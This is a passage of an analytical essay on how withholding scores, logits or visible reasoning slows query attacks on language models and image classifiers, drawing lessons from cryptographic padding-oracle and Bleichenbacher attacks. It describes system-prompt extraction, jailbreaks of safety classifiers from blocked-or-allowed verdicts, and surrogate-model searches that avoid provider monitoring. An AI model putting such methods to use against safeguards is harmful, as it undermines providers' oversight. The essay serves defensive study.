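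Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a shop chatbot's hidden instructions mention refunds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The chatbot gives a long answer to a certain question 80% of the time if the instructions mention refunds, and 20% of the time if they don't. A long answer therefore raises the chance to 80%, and a short one lowers it to 20%. Either way, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the length of the answer reveals 0.28 bits. This figure excludes any other information in the answer, such as opening hours, that doesn't help determine whether the instructions mention refunds.

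Mutual information sets a minimum on the number of queries. An attacker who must identify one of 2²⁰ possibilities needs 20 bits, so if no reply reveals more than *I* bits, they need at least 20/*I* replies on average.

| Type of reply | Bits per reply | Fewest replies needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of 256 equally likely values | 8 | 3 |
| Yes or no, equally likely | 1 | 20 |
| Yes or no, with "yes" 1% of the time | 0.081 | 248 |

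In the last row, a "no" rules out only 1% of the remaining possibilities, which gives 0.0145 bits. A "yes" rules out 99% of them and gives 6.64 bits, but only one reply in 100 is a "yes". The average reply gives 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.081 bits.

Replacing a detailed score with a verdict could therefore raise the minimum about sevenfold, from 3 to 20, or about eightyfold, from 3 to 248. As in the thimble game, the increase depends on how predictable the replies are. It is larger for a filter that blocks nearly everything, because that filter's replies are very predictable.

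### Measurements on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (NeurIPS 2025) tested this on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. They tried to extract hidden system messages, get harmful answers, and recover articles they had made a model unlearn. For each goal, they compared four levels of disclosure: the answer text alone, the text with logits, the text with the model's visible reasoning, and all three together.

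When attackers could see only the model's text, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and adding the visible reasoning instead of the logits cut it to a few dozen. These figures are rough and cover very different goals, and the researchers stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. Still, the gaps are large enough to suggest that visible reasoning, which some providers show for transparency, can help an attacker even more than logits do.

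The researchers also estimated the bits per query and plotted them against the number of queries on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the bits per query halves the number of queries. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that tried paraphrases without using the replies, it was between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra output made little difference to them.

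Kaneko and Baldwin describe all seven adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1. Their results include one exception, a *p*-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. But they ran 21 such tests (three goals on each of seven models), and chance would produce about one result below 0.05.

The estimate of leaked bits may also be too low. The researchers trained another language model to relate the replies to the attack's success, using methods designed to give a value no higher than the true one. They call this conservative, but if the true leak is larger than the estimate, an attacker may need fewer queries than the provider calculates.

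Lowering the temperature reduced the leak and slowed attacks. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (MBZUAI, 2025) suggests that providers who reveal extra output could compensate with a lower temperature and query limits. However, a lower temperature would make answers more repetitive, and many interfaces let customers set it themselves.

### What the theorem gets wrong

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem. It states that an attacker who wants to be wrong with a probability of at most *ε* needs at least

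log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

queries. A simple case shows that this can't be right in general. Suppose the attacker wants to know a yes-or-no fact, with even odds, and the reply always gives the correct answer. Each reply then carries 1 bit. For an error of 0.001, the formula demands log₂(1,000) = 9.97, or ten queries, yet the attacker knows the answer after one.

The correct minimum comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information behind it. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain, a yes-or-no fact with even odds has to be treated separately from facts with many possible values. For the yes-or-no case, the inequality gives

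*N* ≥ (1 − *h*(*ε*)) / *I*,

where *N* is the number of queries and *I* is the most that any one reply can reveal, whatever the attacker has already learned. At an error of 0.001, *h*(*ε*) is 0.011, so the minimum is 0.99, which means one query.

The paper's conclusion that *NI* is at least log₂(1/*ε*) doesn't follow from its proof. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which in this case means that *h*(*ε*) is at least 1 − *NI*. It then uses the fact that *h*(*ε*) is less than log₂(1/*ε*). Together these imply only that *NI* is greater than 1 − log₂(1/*ε*), which is about −9 in the example and so rules out nothing.

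The formula does hold when the fact has enough possible values, as a hidden system message does. With 2²⁰ equally likely possibilities and 1-bit replies, the paper's more detailed version of the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries, close to the 20 in the table above. The short formula gives a minimum of 10, which is correct but a weaker bound.

The term log₂(1/*ε*) also belongs in the calculation when replies are sometimes wrong. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses yes-or-no replies that are each wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If 10% are wrong, repeating the question until one answer is four ahead of the other takes about five replies on average and brings the chance of error below 0.001. Taking the majority of nine replies is also enough. For an error of 0.001, the table compares the average number of replies that is sufficient with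 the two minimums.

| Wrong replies | Bits per reply | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Enough on average | Minimum stated by Kaneko and Baldwin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 9 | 22 | 84 |

The stated minimum is too high in every row, but the values in the fourth column rise as the bits per reply fall, at nearly the rate that Kaneko and Baldwin measured. As wrong replies increase from 10% to 30%, the bits per reply fall by a factor of about 4.5, and the number of replies rises by about the same factor.

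Other theory supports this inverse pattern. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a formula, accurate to within a constant factor, for the number of observations needed to decide between two explanations. The number depends on how much the distribution of observations differs between the two explanations. One measure of that difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, equals the mutual information when both explanations are equally likely. The measured pattern is therefore plausible, even though the paper's proof doesn't establish it.

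The paper's second proof, that an attacker can come close to the minimum, also contains an error. It uses the KL divergence, the average evidence gained per reply, in place of mutual information. When 10% of replies are wrong, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A reply can't reveal 2.54 bits about a yes-or-no fact, which contains only 1 bit.

### Finding an input that works

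Even a corrected theorem would apply only to attackers who want to learn a fact, such as the wording of a system message. An attacker who wants a harmful answer must instead find an input that produces one.

When replies reveal nothing, no number of queries will uncover a hidden fact. But if one prompt in 1,000 works, an attacker who tries prompts at random will still succeed after about 1,000 attempts on average, without learning anything from the failures. That number depends on how common working prompts are, which bits per query doesn't measure.

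There is also a problem with how Kaneko and Baldwin define the fact in their tests of harmful answers. They define it as whether the attack succeeded, which they judged by running the answer through a moderation service. In principle, the text alone is then enough to determine the fact, and logits add no information about it. Logits can still help the search, because they may show which of two failed prompts came closer to succeeding. To capture that, the measure would have to include how much a reply reveals about other inputs as well as the one the attacker has just tried.

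In optimization theory, which studies the search for a good input directly, the number of bits in a reply can be a poor guide to how many queries the search needs. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) considers a searcher who picks points on a bowl-shaped function and receives the exact height at each one. An exact number can have endless decimal places, so each reply could carry an unlimited number of bits. Yet in the worst case, the number of queries needed still grows almost as fast as the square of the number of dimensions.

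Conversely, a reply can lose most of its bits without slowing the search much. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) compared noisy function values with yes-or-no comparisons between two points and showed that the error shrinks at the same rate with both. If this carried over to language models, replacing a noisy score with "better" or "worse" would do little to slow an attacker.

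The number of queries needed for greater precision also differs. With yes-or-no replies that are sometimes wrong, halving the chance of being wrong about a fact takes a roughly fixed number of extra replies, however small that chance already is. Scarlett and Cevher give the example of a search for the lowest value of a bowl-shaped function, using noisy readings of its height and slope. Getting twice as close to that value takes about twice as many queries.

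Like Karabag and colleagues' proof, these results don't carry over directly to prompts, but they show that a provider can't tell how much harder it has made a search just by counting the bits it removed.

### Image classifiers

The longest-running research on how hiding scores affects attacks uses image classifiers. The usual test is to find a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Without the weights, a score-based search estimates the gradient from the probabilities the classifier returns, while a decision-only search uses only the label.

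*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on the same classifier under different restrictions. The goal each time was to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label, chosen at random from 1,000.

| What the attacker could see | Success rate | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
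| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but one of the probabilities made the attack about four times as long, and hiding the last one made it another 54 times as long. Returning a single score may therefore be much closer to returning all of them than to returning none.

At the prices of the time, the full increase in queries, about 230-fold, would have cost an attacker only thousands of dollars. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the probabilities and $6,500 with the label alone. Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019). At that speed, the attack would have taken six minutes with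 all the probabilities and 25 hours with the label alone.

Decision-only searches then became more efficient. Chen and colleagues reported needing significantly fewer queries than several earlier methods, and by 2020 *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* was studying what such searches could do with fewer than 1,000. Score-based searches also improved. *BO-DBA* (2021) describes typical decision-only methods as taking tens of thousands to millions of queries, while the best score-based ones needed under a thousand. These studies had different goals and allowed different amounts of change to the picture, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, a provider relying on the 2018 figure of 2.7 million queries would soon have had much less protection than it expected.

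Some early defences tried to hide the gradient instead of the scores. They altered the classifier so that small changes to a picture had almost no visible effect on its output, which left gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient. Misleading pictures still existed, but researchers sometimes concluded from the failure of these attacks that the classifier was robust. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the first effective decision-only attack on large, realistic image datasets. The attack needed only the label, so hiding the gradient did not hinder it, and it succeeded against defensive distillation, one of these defences.

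Attackers may also have substitutes for a hidden score when they target language models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that a blocked-or-allowed verdict was enough to defeat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the search set off many flags, which would probably have got an ordinary account banned. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence a model expresses in its text can also serve as a score.

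### Searching on a surrogate model

Attackers can avoid much of this slowdown by searching on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that they control. They can see all of the surrogate's logits and gradients and make as many attempts as they like without the provider seeing them. They then try the resulting inputs on the target. This works if the two models make similar mistakes, which they often do when they were trained on similar data.

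A surrogate reduces the attacker's uncertainty before the first query. Suppose it narrows the 2²⁰ possibilities to 1,024 equally likely ones. The attacker then needs 10 bits of information instead of 20. If each yes-or-no reply rules out half the remaining candidates, that saves only ten queries. But if the attacker can only test candidates one at a time, the average falls from about 524,000 queries to about 500. A good surrogate therefore saves more queries when the target's interface reveals less.

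Early experiments showed a smaller version of this effect. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used four surrogates to guide a decision-only search on an image classifier. The search needed fewer than 3,500 queries to match what other methods achieved with 10,000.

Some attacks don't need the target's replies until the final test. Zhang and colleagues altered 57 pictures using only open models, then checked whether commercial models still recognized the main object. The alterations fooled GPT-4o mini 93% of the time, GPT-5 mini 72% and Claude Opus 4 32%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's models process images much as the open models do. If so, OpenAI's choice of a common design did more to expose its models to this attack than anything their interface returned.

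Surrogates can also fail completely. Ilyas and colleagues note that pictures altered using a surrogate often don't work on the target model when the attacker wants one particular wrong label rather than just any. Zhong and colleagues' planted passages rarely worked on other retrieval models. Providers can train against this kind of attack too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that in a 2017 competition, one defence trained on misleading pictures from several surrogates held up against nearly every entry.

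Building a good surrogate can require information about the target's training data, which providers seldom publish. An attacker can partly make up for this by training the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs, as Tamber and colleagues did with commercial embedding models. Restricting detailed outputs makes copying harder, but a provider can't prevent it entirely while still selling useful answers.

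### Is it worth withholding scores?

The best argument for withholding is that it makes attacks longer, which gives the provider more chances to notice them. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks took roughly 30 queries with visible reasoning and roughly 1,000 without it. If each query independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of alerting the provider, the shorter attack has a 3% chance of raising an alert and the longer one has a 63% chance. An attacker who loses an account partway through also has to pay for a new one, and may have to start again if the provider has changed its filter in the meantime.

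Hiding the scores also makes rate limits more effective. MBZUAI points out that if each reply reveals *I* bits and the provider allows *N* queries an hour, an attacker can learn at most *N* × *I* bits an hour. At 10 queries an hour, learning the 20 bits in the earlier example would take under an hour with 8-bit replies and about a day with 0.081-bit replies. An attacker with ten accounts could divide either time by ten, so the limit has to apply to each person and not just each account, which is harder to enforce.

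Without monitoring or limits, the extra queries may barely slow an attacker down. Going from a hundred queries to a thousand would have cost about $2 at the image classifier's price. If the first attacker publishes the result, later attackers don't have to pay the full price, as with recovering a model's final layer. The provider also can't withhold everything, because customers need to know whether they got an answer.

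The history of image classifiers suggests that hiding the scores can also mislead the provider. If a company tests its model only through the restricted interface and finds no harmful input, it may conclude that the model is safe when the search was too weak to find one. Testing with full access to the scores gives a better idea of what a more efficient search, or a good surrogate model, might find later.

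Whether withholding information is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the provider can recognize a search. *Blacklight* (2020), a defence for image classifiers that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected one decision-only attack after fewer than 40 queries on average. A detector that fast would also have caught the score-based attack of 11,550 queries, so hiding the scores would have added little. Withholding may help more with language models. With an equally fast detector for prompts, an attack that used visible reasoning and needed only a few dozen queries might finish before the provider noticed, while one that had only the text and needed a thousand probably wouldn't.

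## How did cryptography learn to deny attackers a usable oracle?

A web server that decrypts strangers' messages has much the same problem as a company that hosts an AI model, because it has to reply and its behaviour depends on what it finds in the message. Since 1998, researchers have repeatedly used differences in servers' behaviour to read encrypted traffic, often with only yes-or-no replies, nearly all of which were "no".

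### Encryption, padding and integrity tags

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that looks random to anyone without the key. Many systems use a block cipher, which scrambles a fixed number of bytes at a time. Older ciphers often use blocks of 8 bytes, and the current standard, AES, uses 16. A byte has 256 possible values.

Messages rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds padding. In one common scheme, every padding byte holds the number of padding bytes. With 8-byte blocks, "HELLO" becomes H E L L O 3 3 3, and the recipient reads the final 3 and removes three bytes. If a message already fills its last block, the sender adds a block of eight 8s. A message that ends in 7 4 3 has invalid padding, because a final 3 should follow two other 3s.

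Encryption doesn't always stop people from changing a message. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with a secret bit using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext then flips the same bit of the decrypted message. In the usual computer encoding, the characters "1" and "9" differ in a single bit, so someone who knows where a payment order states the amount could change $100 to $900 without the key.

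To detect such changes, the sender attaches an integrity tag, also called a message authentication code (MAC), which is a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. Someone without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security as a game that an attacker should be unable to win. The game for chosen-ciphertext security goes like this:

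1. The attacker picks two messages of the same length.
2. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the ciphertext, *C*.
3. The attacker may submit any ciphertext except *C* and see what it decrypts to, as many times as they like.
4. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better, which means that

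|Pr(correct guess) − ½|

stays negligibly small.

An attacker wins this game immediately against the bit-flipping cipher. The attacker flips one bit of *C*, submits the result, and gets back one of the two messages with one bit changed. If the scheme also puts a tag on the ciphertext, the same request gets the reply "invalid" whichever message the referee chose. The attacker learns nothing from that reply because they could have predicted it.

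The service in step 3 is a decryption oracle. Computer scientists took the word "oracle" from Alan Turing, who used it in 1939 for an imaginary device that answers one kind of question without showing how. Bleichenbacher pointed out in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) that people often treated a weakness to this kind of attack as theoretical, because real servers don't decrypt messages for strangers and return the contents. But servers did return error messages, which were enough for the attack to work.

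### A byte in at most 256 tries

The standard textbook example comes from Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002). It concerns CBC, a popular way of using a block cipher on long messages. Before encrypting each block, the sender combines it with the previous ciphertext block by XOR. The recipient reverses this:

*Pᵢ* = *D*(*Cᵢ*) ⊕ *Cᵢ*₋₁,

where *D* is the block cipher's decryption, *Cᵢ* is a ciphertext block and *Pᵢ* is the matching block of the message. The attacker can't compute *D*, but can alter *Cᵢ*₋₁, which travels over the open network. Any change to its last byte makes the same change to the last byte of *Pᵢ*.

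Suppose that byte is the letter "S", which computers store as 83. The attacker sends altered copies, and the server returns an error whenever the padding is invalid.

| Change to the last byte | Last byte after decryption | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83 ⊕ 0 = 83 | Bad padding |
| 1 | 83 ⊕ 1 = 82 | Bad padding |
| 2 | 83 ⊕ 2 = 81 | Bad padding |
| … | … | … |
| 82 | 83 ⊕ 82 = 1 | No padding error |

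A final byte of 1 is always valid padding, and exactly one of the 256 possible changes produces it. When the error disappears, the attacker knows that the altered byte is 1 and can undo the change to recover the original byte (1 ⊕ 82 = 83). This takes at most 256 tries and about 128 on average. Occasionally the block ends in a longer valid pattern, such as 2 2, but the attacker can rule this out with a few extra queries.

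The attacker can then aim for the pattern 2 2 to expose the next byte, and so on through the block. Vaudenay calculated that an 8-byte block takes an average of 1,024 queries, although it has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible values. Each reply reveals very little (about 0.04 bits for the first one), but the padding rule lets the attacker find each of the eight bytes separately.

A real system's exposure depended on what it did after an error. TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites, ended the session after an error and used a new key for the next one. An attacker therefore had one try per session, with a 1-in-256 chance of getting the last byte. A version of TLS for mobile phones was more exposed because it sent padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open. SSH version 2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, was safe if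 users turned on its optional integrity tag, because it checked the tag before the padding.

Vaudenay also tried several ways to repair CBC. Encrypting everything two or three times didn't help. A newer method with a mathematical proof of security did even worse, because the yes-or-no replies exposed part of its secret key. The proof was correct, but it only covered attackers without access to a padding oracle. Changing the padding didn't solve the problem either. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) found that several popular padding schemes had the same weakness, and recommended always combining encryption with an integrity check.

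### About a million queries for RSA

Bleichenbacher had found a similar oracle four years earlier in RSA, a system in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the owner of the private key can decrypt. The message is a number *m*, and the ciphertext is

*c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*,

where *e* and *n* are the public key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. With *e* = 3 and *n* = 33, the message 4 becomes 64 mod 33 = 31. Anyone can multiply that ciphertext by 2³ = 8, which gives 248 mod 33 = 17. This is the correct ciphertext for 8, so they have doubled the hidden message without knowing what it was.

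Browsers used RSA to send the server a secret, from which both sides computed the keys for the session. A format called PKCS #1 required the padded secret to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero and then the secret. Some servers returned a distinctive error if the format was wrong. An attacker who did not get that error knew that the decrypted number began with 0 and 2, and so lay within a narrow range.

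Suppose, for example, that all numbers are between 0 and 999, and the server accepts only those from 200 to 299. An attacker who has captured a valid message knows that the hidden number is one of 100 values. If the server also accepts five times the number, reduced to its last three digits, the hidden number must be between 240 and 259, because only those values give a product from 1,200 to 1,299. If it also accepts 50 times the number, reduced the same way, only 244 and 245 remain.

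For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher estimated that an attacker would need about a million (2²⁰) queries. Nearly all of them go into finding the first few acceptable multiples, because only about one random number in 360,000 has the right format. The rest of the attack takes about 11,000 queries. In tests on a simulated server, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, checked three real servers and found that two leaked information through their error messages.

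As with image classifiers, the search later became more efficient. *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018) reports that a 2012 version of the attack needed about 10,000 queries on average against the most informative servers and about 18 million against the least informative.

Bleichenbacher recommended a newer padding scheme, OAEP, which makes it practically impossible to construct a valid ciphertext without knowing what it contains. But OAEP still depended on careful programming. Kario (2023) notes in *Everlasting ROBOT* that some programs revealed whether the decrypted number began with a zero byte. An attack published in 2001 could exploit this with about one query per bit of the key, or roughly a thousand for a 1,024-bit key.

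### Identical errors, different timings

The designers of TLS kept both CBC and the old RSA padding and tried to hide the errors. For CBC, this meant returning the same error whether the padding or the integrity tag was wrong. In 2003, Canvel and colleagues showed that this wasn't enough for OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, because it skipped the tag check when the padding was invalid and so returned the error sooner. They also got around the limit of one try per session by targeting text that a program sends at the same place in every session, such as a password.

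The next two versions, TLS 1.1 and 1.2, called for servers to check a message's tag even if its padding was invalid, treating the message as if it had no padding. The standards acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, which was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". *Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) showed that attackers could exploit this difference.

The difference came from how TLS computed the tag. The server added 13 bytes of header information to the message's content, then processed the result in 64-byte chunks. The calculation needed nine bytes for its own use, so 55 bytes fitted into one chunk but 56 ran over into another. The table shows what happened with a suitable 64-byte message that included a 20-byte tag.

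| End of the decrypted message | Content | Content plus header | Steps to compute the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid padding, treated as none | 44 bytes | 57 bytes | 5 |
| One valid padding byte | 43 bytes | 56 bytes | 5 |
| Two valid padding bytes | 42 bytes | 55 bytes | 4 |

The server therefore replied slightly sooner when the message ended in two valid padding bytes. On their project page, AlFardan and Paterson put the difference at a few hundred processor cycles. Their test server ran 187 cycles in a tenth of a microsecond.

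Because the signal is so small, AlFardan and Paterson expected to time each of the 65,536 possible two-byte combinations 128 times to distinguish it from noise. That comes to 2²³, or about 8.4 million, sessions to recover one block, which they estimated would take 64 hours from the same local network. They didn't run the full attack on TLS, but they showed that an attacker who already knew one of the block's last two bytes could reliably recover the other with 65,536 sessions.

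The attack was much more practical against DTLS, a relative of TLS for uses such as internet calls and games, because an error does not necessarily end a DTLS session. The researchers saw no significant danger to ordinary TLS users from the attack in its existing form. However, every implementation they examined, including software that followed the standard exactly, was vulnerable to the new attack, a variant of it or an older one. PolarSSL was protected in its default configuration only because it broke the standard by not sending error messages. Random delays did not solve the problem because an attacker can average them out.

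### One error or several

Two years before Lucky Thirteen, Paterson and two colleagues proved that the same TLS design was secure, assuming that an attacker can't tell why a decryption failed. Lucky Thirteen showed that real software didn't satisfy this assumption, so the attack didn't contradict the proof.

Boldyreva, Degabriele, Paterson and Stam examined the general problem in *On Symmetric Encryption with Distinguishable Decryption Failures* (2013). A well-known theorem shows that a scheme is secure in the chosen-ciphertext game if it meets two simpler conditions. It must hide messages from attackers who can't ask for decryptions, and it must prevent anyone without the key from producing a new ciphertext that the recipient accepts. The second condition makes the decryption oracle useless, because the attacker can predict that every new ciphertext will get the reply "invalid".

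This reasoning fails if there are two kinds of error. A scheme could reject every forgery, but return error A if the first bit of the decrypted message is 0 and error B if it is 1. It would meet both conditions, because an attacker still couldn't forge anything. But an attacker could learn the first bit of someone else's message by damaging only the tag on its ciphertext and submitting the result.

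Boldyreva and colleagues showed that the theorem can fail when attackers can tell errors apart, so a proof has to account for every error they can distinguish. A server that returns the same error message at two different speeds counts as having two errors. The original argument still works if attackers can trigger only one of the errors, because they can then predict every reply.

### The RSA flaw returns

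TLS used a different defense for RSA. If the decrypted message had the wrong format, the server was supposed to continue with a random secret. The connection would then fail at a later step, just as it would if an attacker had sent a well-formed message without knowing the secret inside.

The idea was sound but hard to implement correctly. The secret also contained a version number, and in 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa found that some servers revealed whether it was correct. Generating the random secret took time, so doing it only after a failure could create a timing difference. Each new version of TLS added instructions, and TLS 1.2 had two alternative procedures with several variations of each.

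In November 2017, Böck and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and found that 27,965 of them, or 2.8%, were vulnerable to slight variations of the 1998 attack. Of the top 100 sites, 27 were or had been vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. The researchers call these numbers rough estimates. The overall share was probably low because OpenSSL had implemented the countermeasure correctly, but many large sites used equipment from F5, one of nine vendors and open-source projects with vulnerable products.

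Some servers still sent different error codes. Others sent the same error twice, closed the connection or stopped responding, so making the error messages identical would not have been enough. The researchers showed that Facebook's servers were vulnerable by signing a message with the company's private key, and Facebook fixed them within a week of being told. They then found that when they left out the last part of the exchange, the server waited for it only if the RSA message had the right format. Facebook fixed that within a week as well.

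On their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck and colleagues describe the flaw as "hiding in plain sight". Many common tools for testing TLS servers didn't check for it. The researchers' own scan was also incomplete, since it didn't look for timing differences.

Kario tested five cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, and found timing leaks in all of them. In M2Crypto, failed decryptions ran different code, which changed the time they took by about 0.6 microseconds. That difference was enough to decrypt a message in about nine hours on an ordinary laptop, using 163,000 queries. In GnuTLS, the leak probably came from a call that recorded debugging information. After the call was removed, 34 million measurements of each type of message showed no remaining difference.

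NSS, the cryptographic library Firefox uses, was harder to repair. A new way of handling failures cut the timing difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds, but didn't eliminate it. NSS did its arithmetic with general-purpose code that dropped leading zeros to save time, so it handled smaller numbers slightly faster. OpenSSL had the same flaw. Its timing difference was only about 30 nanoseconds, but was easier to detect because OpenSSL's response times were much steadier. They typically varied by about 12 times the timing difference, compared with about 230 times in NSS.

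OpenSSL released a fix in February 2023 that reduced any remaining timing difference to less than 10 nanoseconds. Red Hat, the software company where Kario works, has since found many more vulnerable implementations. It warns that most affected applications that use OpenSSL have received workarounds rather than complete fixes.

### Checking integrity first

The most reliable repair for CBC is to change the order of the steps. TLS "famously did it the wrong way round", according to ImperialViolet's security blog post *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013). It computed the tag on the message, added the padding, and then encrypted everything. The server therefore had to decrypt data that an attacker might have altered, and interpret the padding, before it could check the tag.

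In encrypt-then-MAC, the sender pads and encrypts the message, then computes the tag on the ciphertext. The recipient checks the tag before decrypting. An altered ciphertext fails this check whatever the message contains, so the padding code never processes it and can't leak anything about the message.

Vaudenay initially thought that adding authentication just to prevent padding attacks was overkill. A simpler fix put an unkeyed checksum inside the encrypted message, but another cryptographer, David Wagner, then found a way around it. An attacker who could get the sender to add chosen text to a secret message could test a guess at the secret by putting the guess's checksum in that text, cutting off the rest of the ciphertext, and seeing whether the recipient accepted what remained. Vaudenay concluded that the system needed real authentication and that recipients must check it before the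 padding.

Adoption was slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. TLS 1.2 offered authenticated encryption, which combines encryption and an integrity tag in one algorithm. But AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey in which only 11.4% of 200,000 websites supported TLS 1.2, and most major browsers didn't support it yet. TLS added encrypt-then-MAC as an option for CBC in 2014.

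### Constant-time code

Checking the tag can itself create an oracle. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte tag with the correct one from left to right and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. If an attacker could measure the delay perfectly, they could find the tag one byte at a time in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, instead of searching 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

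Constant-time code prevents this by doing the same work whatever the secret data is. The server compares all 16 bytes, combines any differences into a single number, and checks that number only at the end. More generally, the secret must not affect which instructions the program runs or which memory locations it reads. Because this avoids creating a timing difference, the server doesn't need to delay fast replies to match slow ones. However, the program can't skip any of the work, even when most of it is unnecessary.

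Programmers have to apply this to every step that handles the secret. RSA software commonly multiplies a ciphertext by a random number before decrypting it, so that an attacker can't link the timing to the message. It then has to remove the random factor, and the leaks in NSS and OpenSSL came from that step. Kario rewrote the arithmetic for this step in about 200 lines of code and found no timing differences on four types of processor. Kario suggests testing for timing differences regularly, because a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could reintroduce a shortcut.

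### Failing without an error

With implicit rejection, a failed decryption produces a random-looking result instead of an error. ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024 as FIPS 203, uses this method. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The sender encrypts a random value, from which both sides derive the key. The recipient decrypts the ciphertext *c*, encrypts the result again, and checks whether this reproduces *c* exactly. The key is then

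- the one derived from the decrypted value, if the two ciphertexts match;
- a hash of *c* and a secret number *z*, stored with the private key, if they don't.

A hash function scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, so the substitute key looks as random as a real one. An attacker who sends an altered ciphertext doesn't know *z*, so they can't calculate the substitute. The connection will still fail later because the two sides have different keys, but that failure doesn't show what went wrong inside the decryption.

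The substitute also has to be the same every time for a given ciphertext. If the recipient chose a new one for each attempt, an attacker who could observe its effects might send the same ciphertext twice and tell that it was invalid because the results differed.

Kario proposes a similar method, implicit rejection, but only as a last resort for software that can't drop the old RSA padding. Both NSS and OpenSSL adopted it. The method computes a substitute message from the private key and the ciphertext, and every program has to do this in the same way. Otherwise, an attacker could send one ciphertext to two servers that share a key but run different software, and a difference between the results would reveal that the format was invalid. Some legitimate programs may also misbehave, because they rely on an error to detect a wrong key. Implicit rejection still needs constant-time code, since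 the 60-nanosecond leak in NSS remained after the change.

### Removing the feature

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, no longer lets browsers send a secret encrypted with RSA. The two sides instead use Diffie–Hellman, in which each contributes a random number and neither sends the resulting key. The server may still prove its identity with an RSA signature, but it doesn't decrypt anything with RSA, so it can't reveal whether a decrypted message had the right format. TLS 1.3 also dropped CBC and allows only authenticated encryption.

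By then, dropping RSA encryption would have caused users fairly little disruption. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, told Böck and colleagues that only about 1% of its connections still used it. Dropping it was harder for email, because the mail app on some old Android phones depended on it. A line of Cisco network devices also depended on it. Cisco had stopped selling the devices and declined to fix them, although its own website appeared to be using them.

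Removing a feature from the newest version of a protocol doesn't protect a server that still supports the old ones. In 2015, Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky showed that attackers could use a vulnerable older server to attack TLS 1.3 connections if both used the same RSA key. Certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity, can create a similar risk. WhatsApp's main website passed the ROBOT scan, but some of its other servers were vulnerable and had a certificate that was also valid for the main site. Böck and colleagues believe a fast enough attacker could have used those servers to impersonate the main site. They recommend turning off RSA encryption on servers, even in older versions of TLS.

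## Which of cryptography's rules work for AI models?

A decryption service can treat every invalid message alike because it can use the integrity tag to check exactly whether a message is valid. Honest users hardly notice the strictness, because their software attaches the right tag for them.

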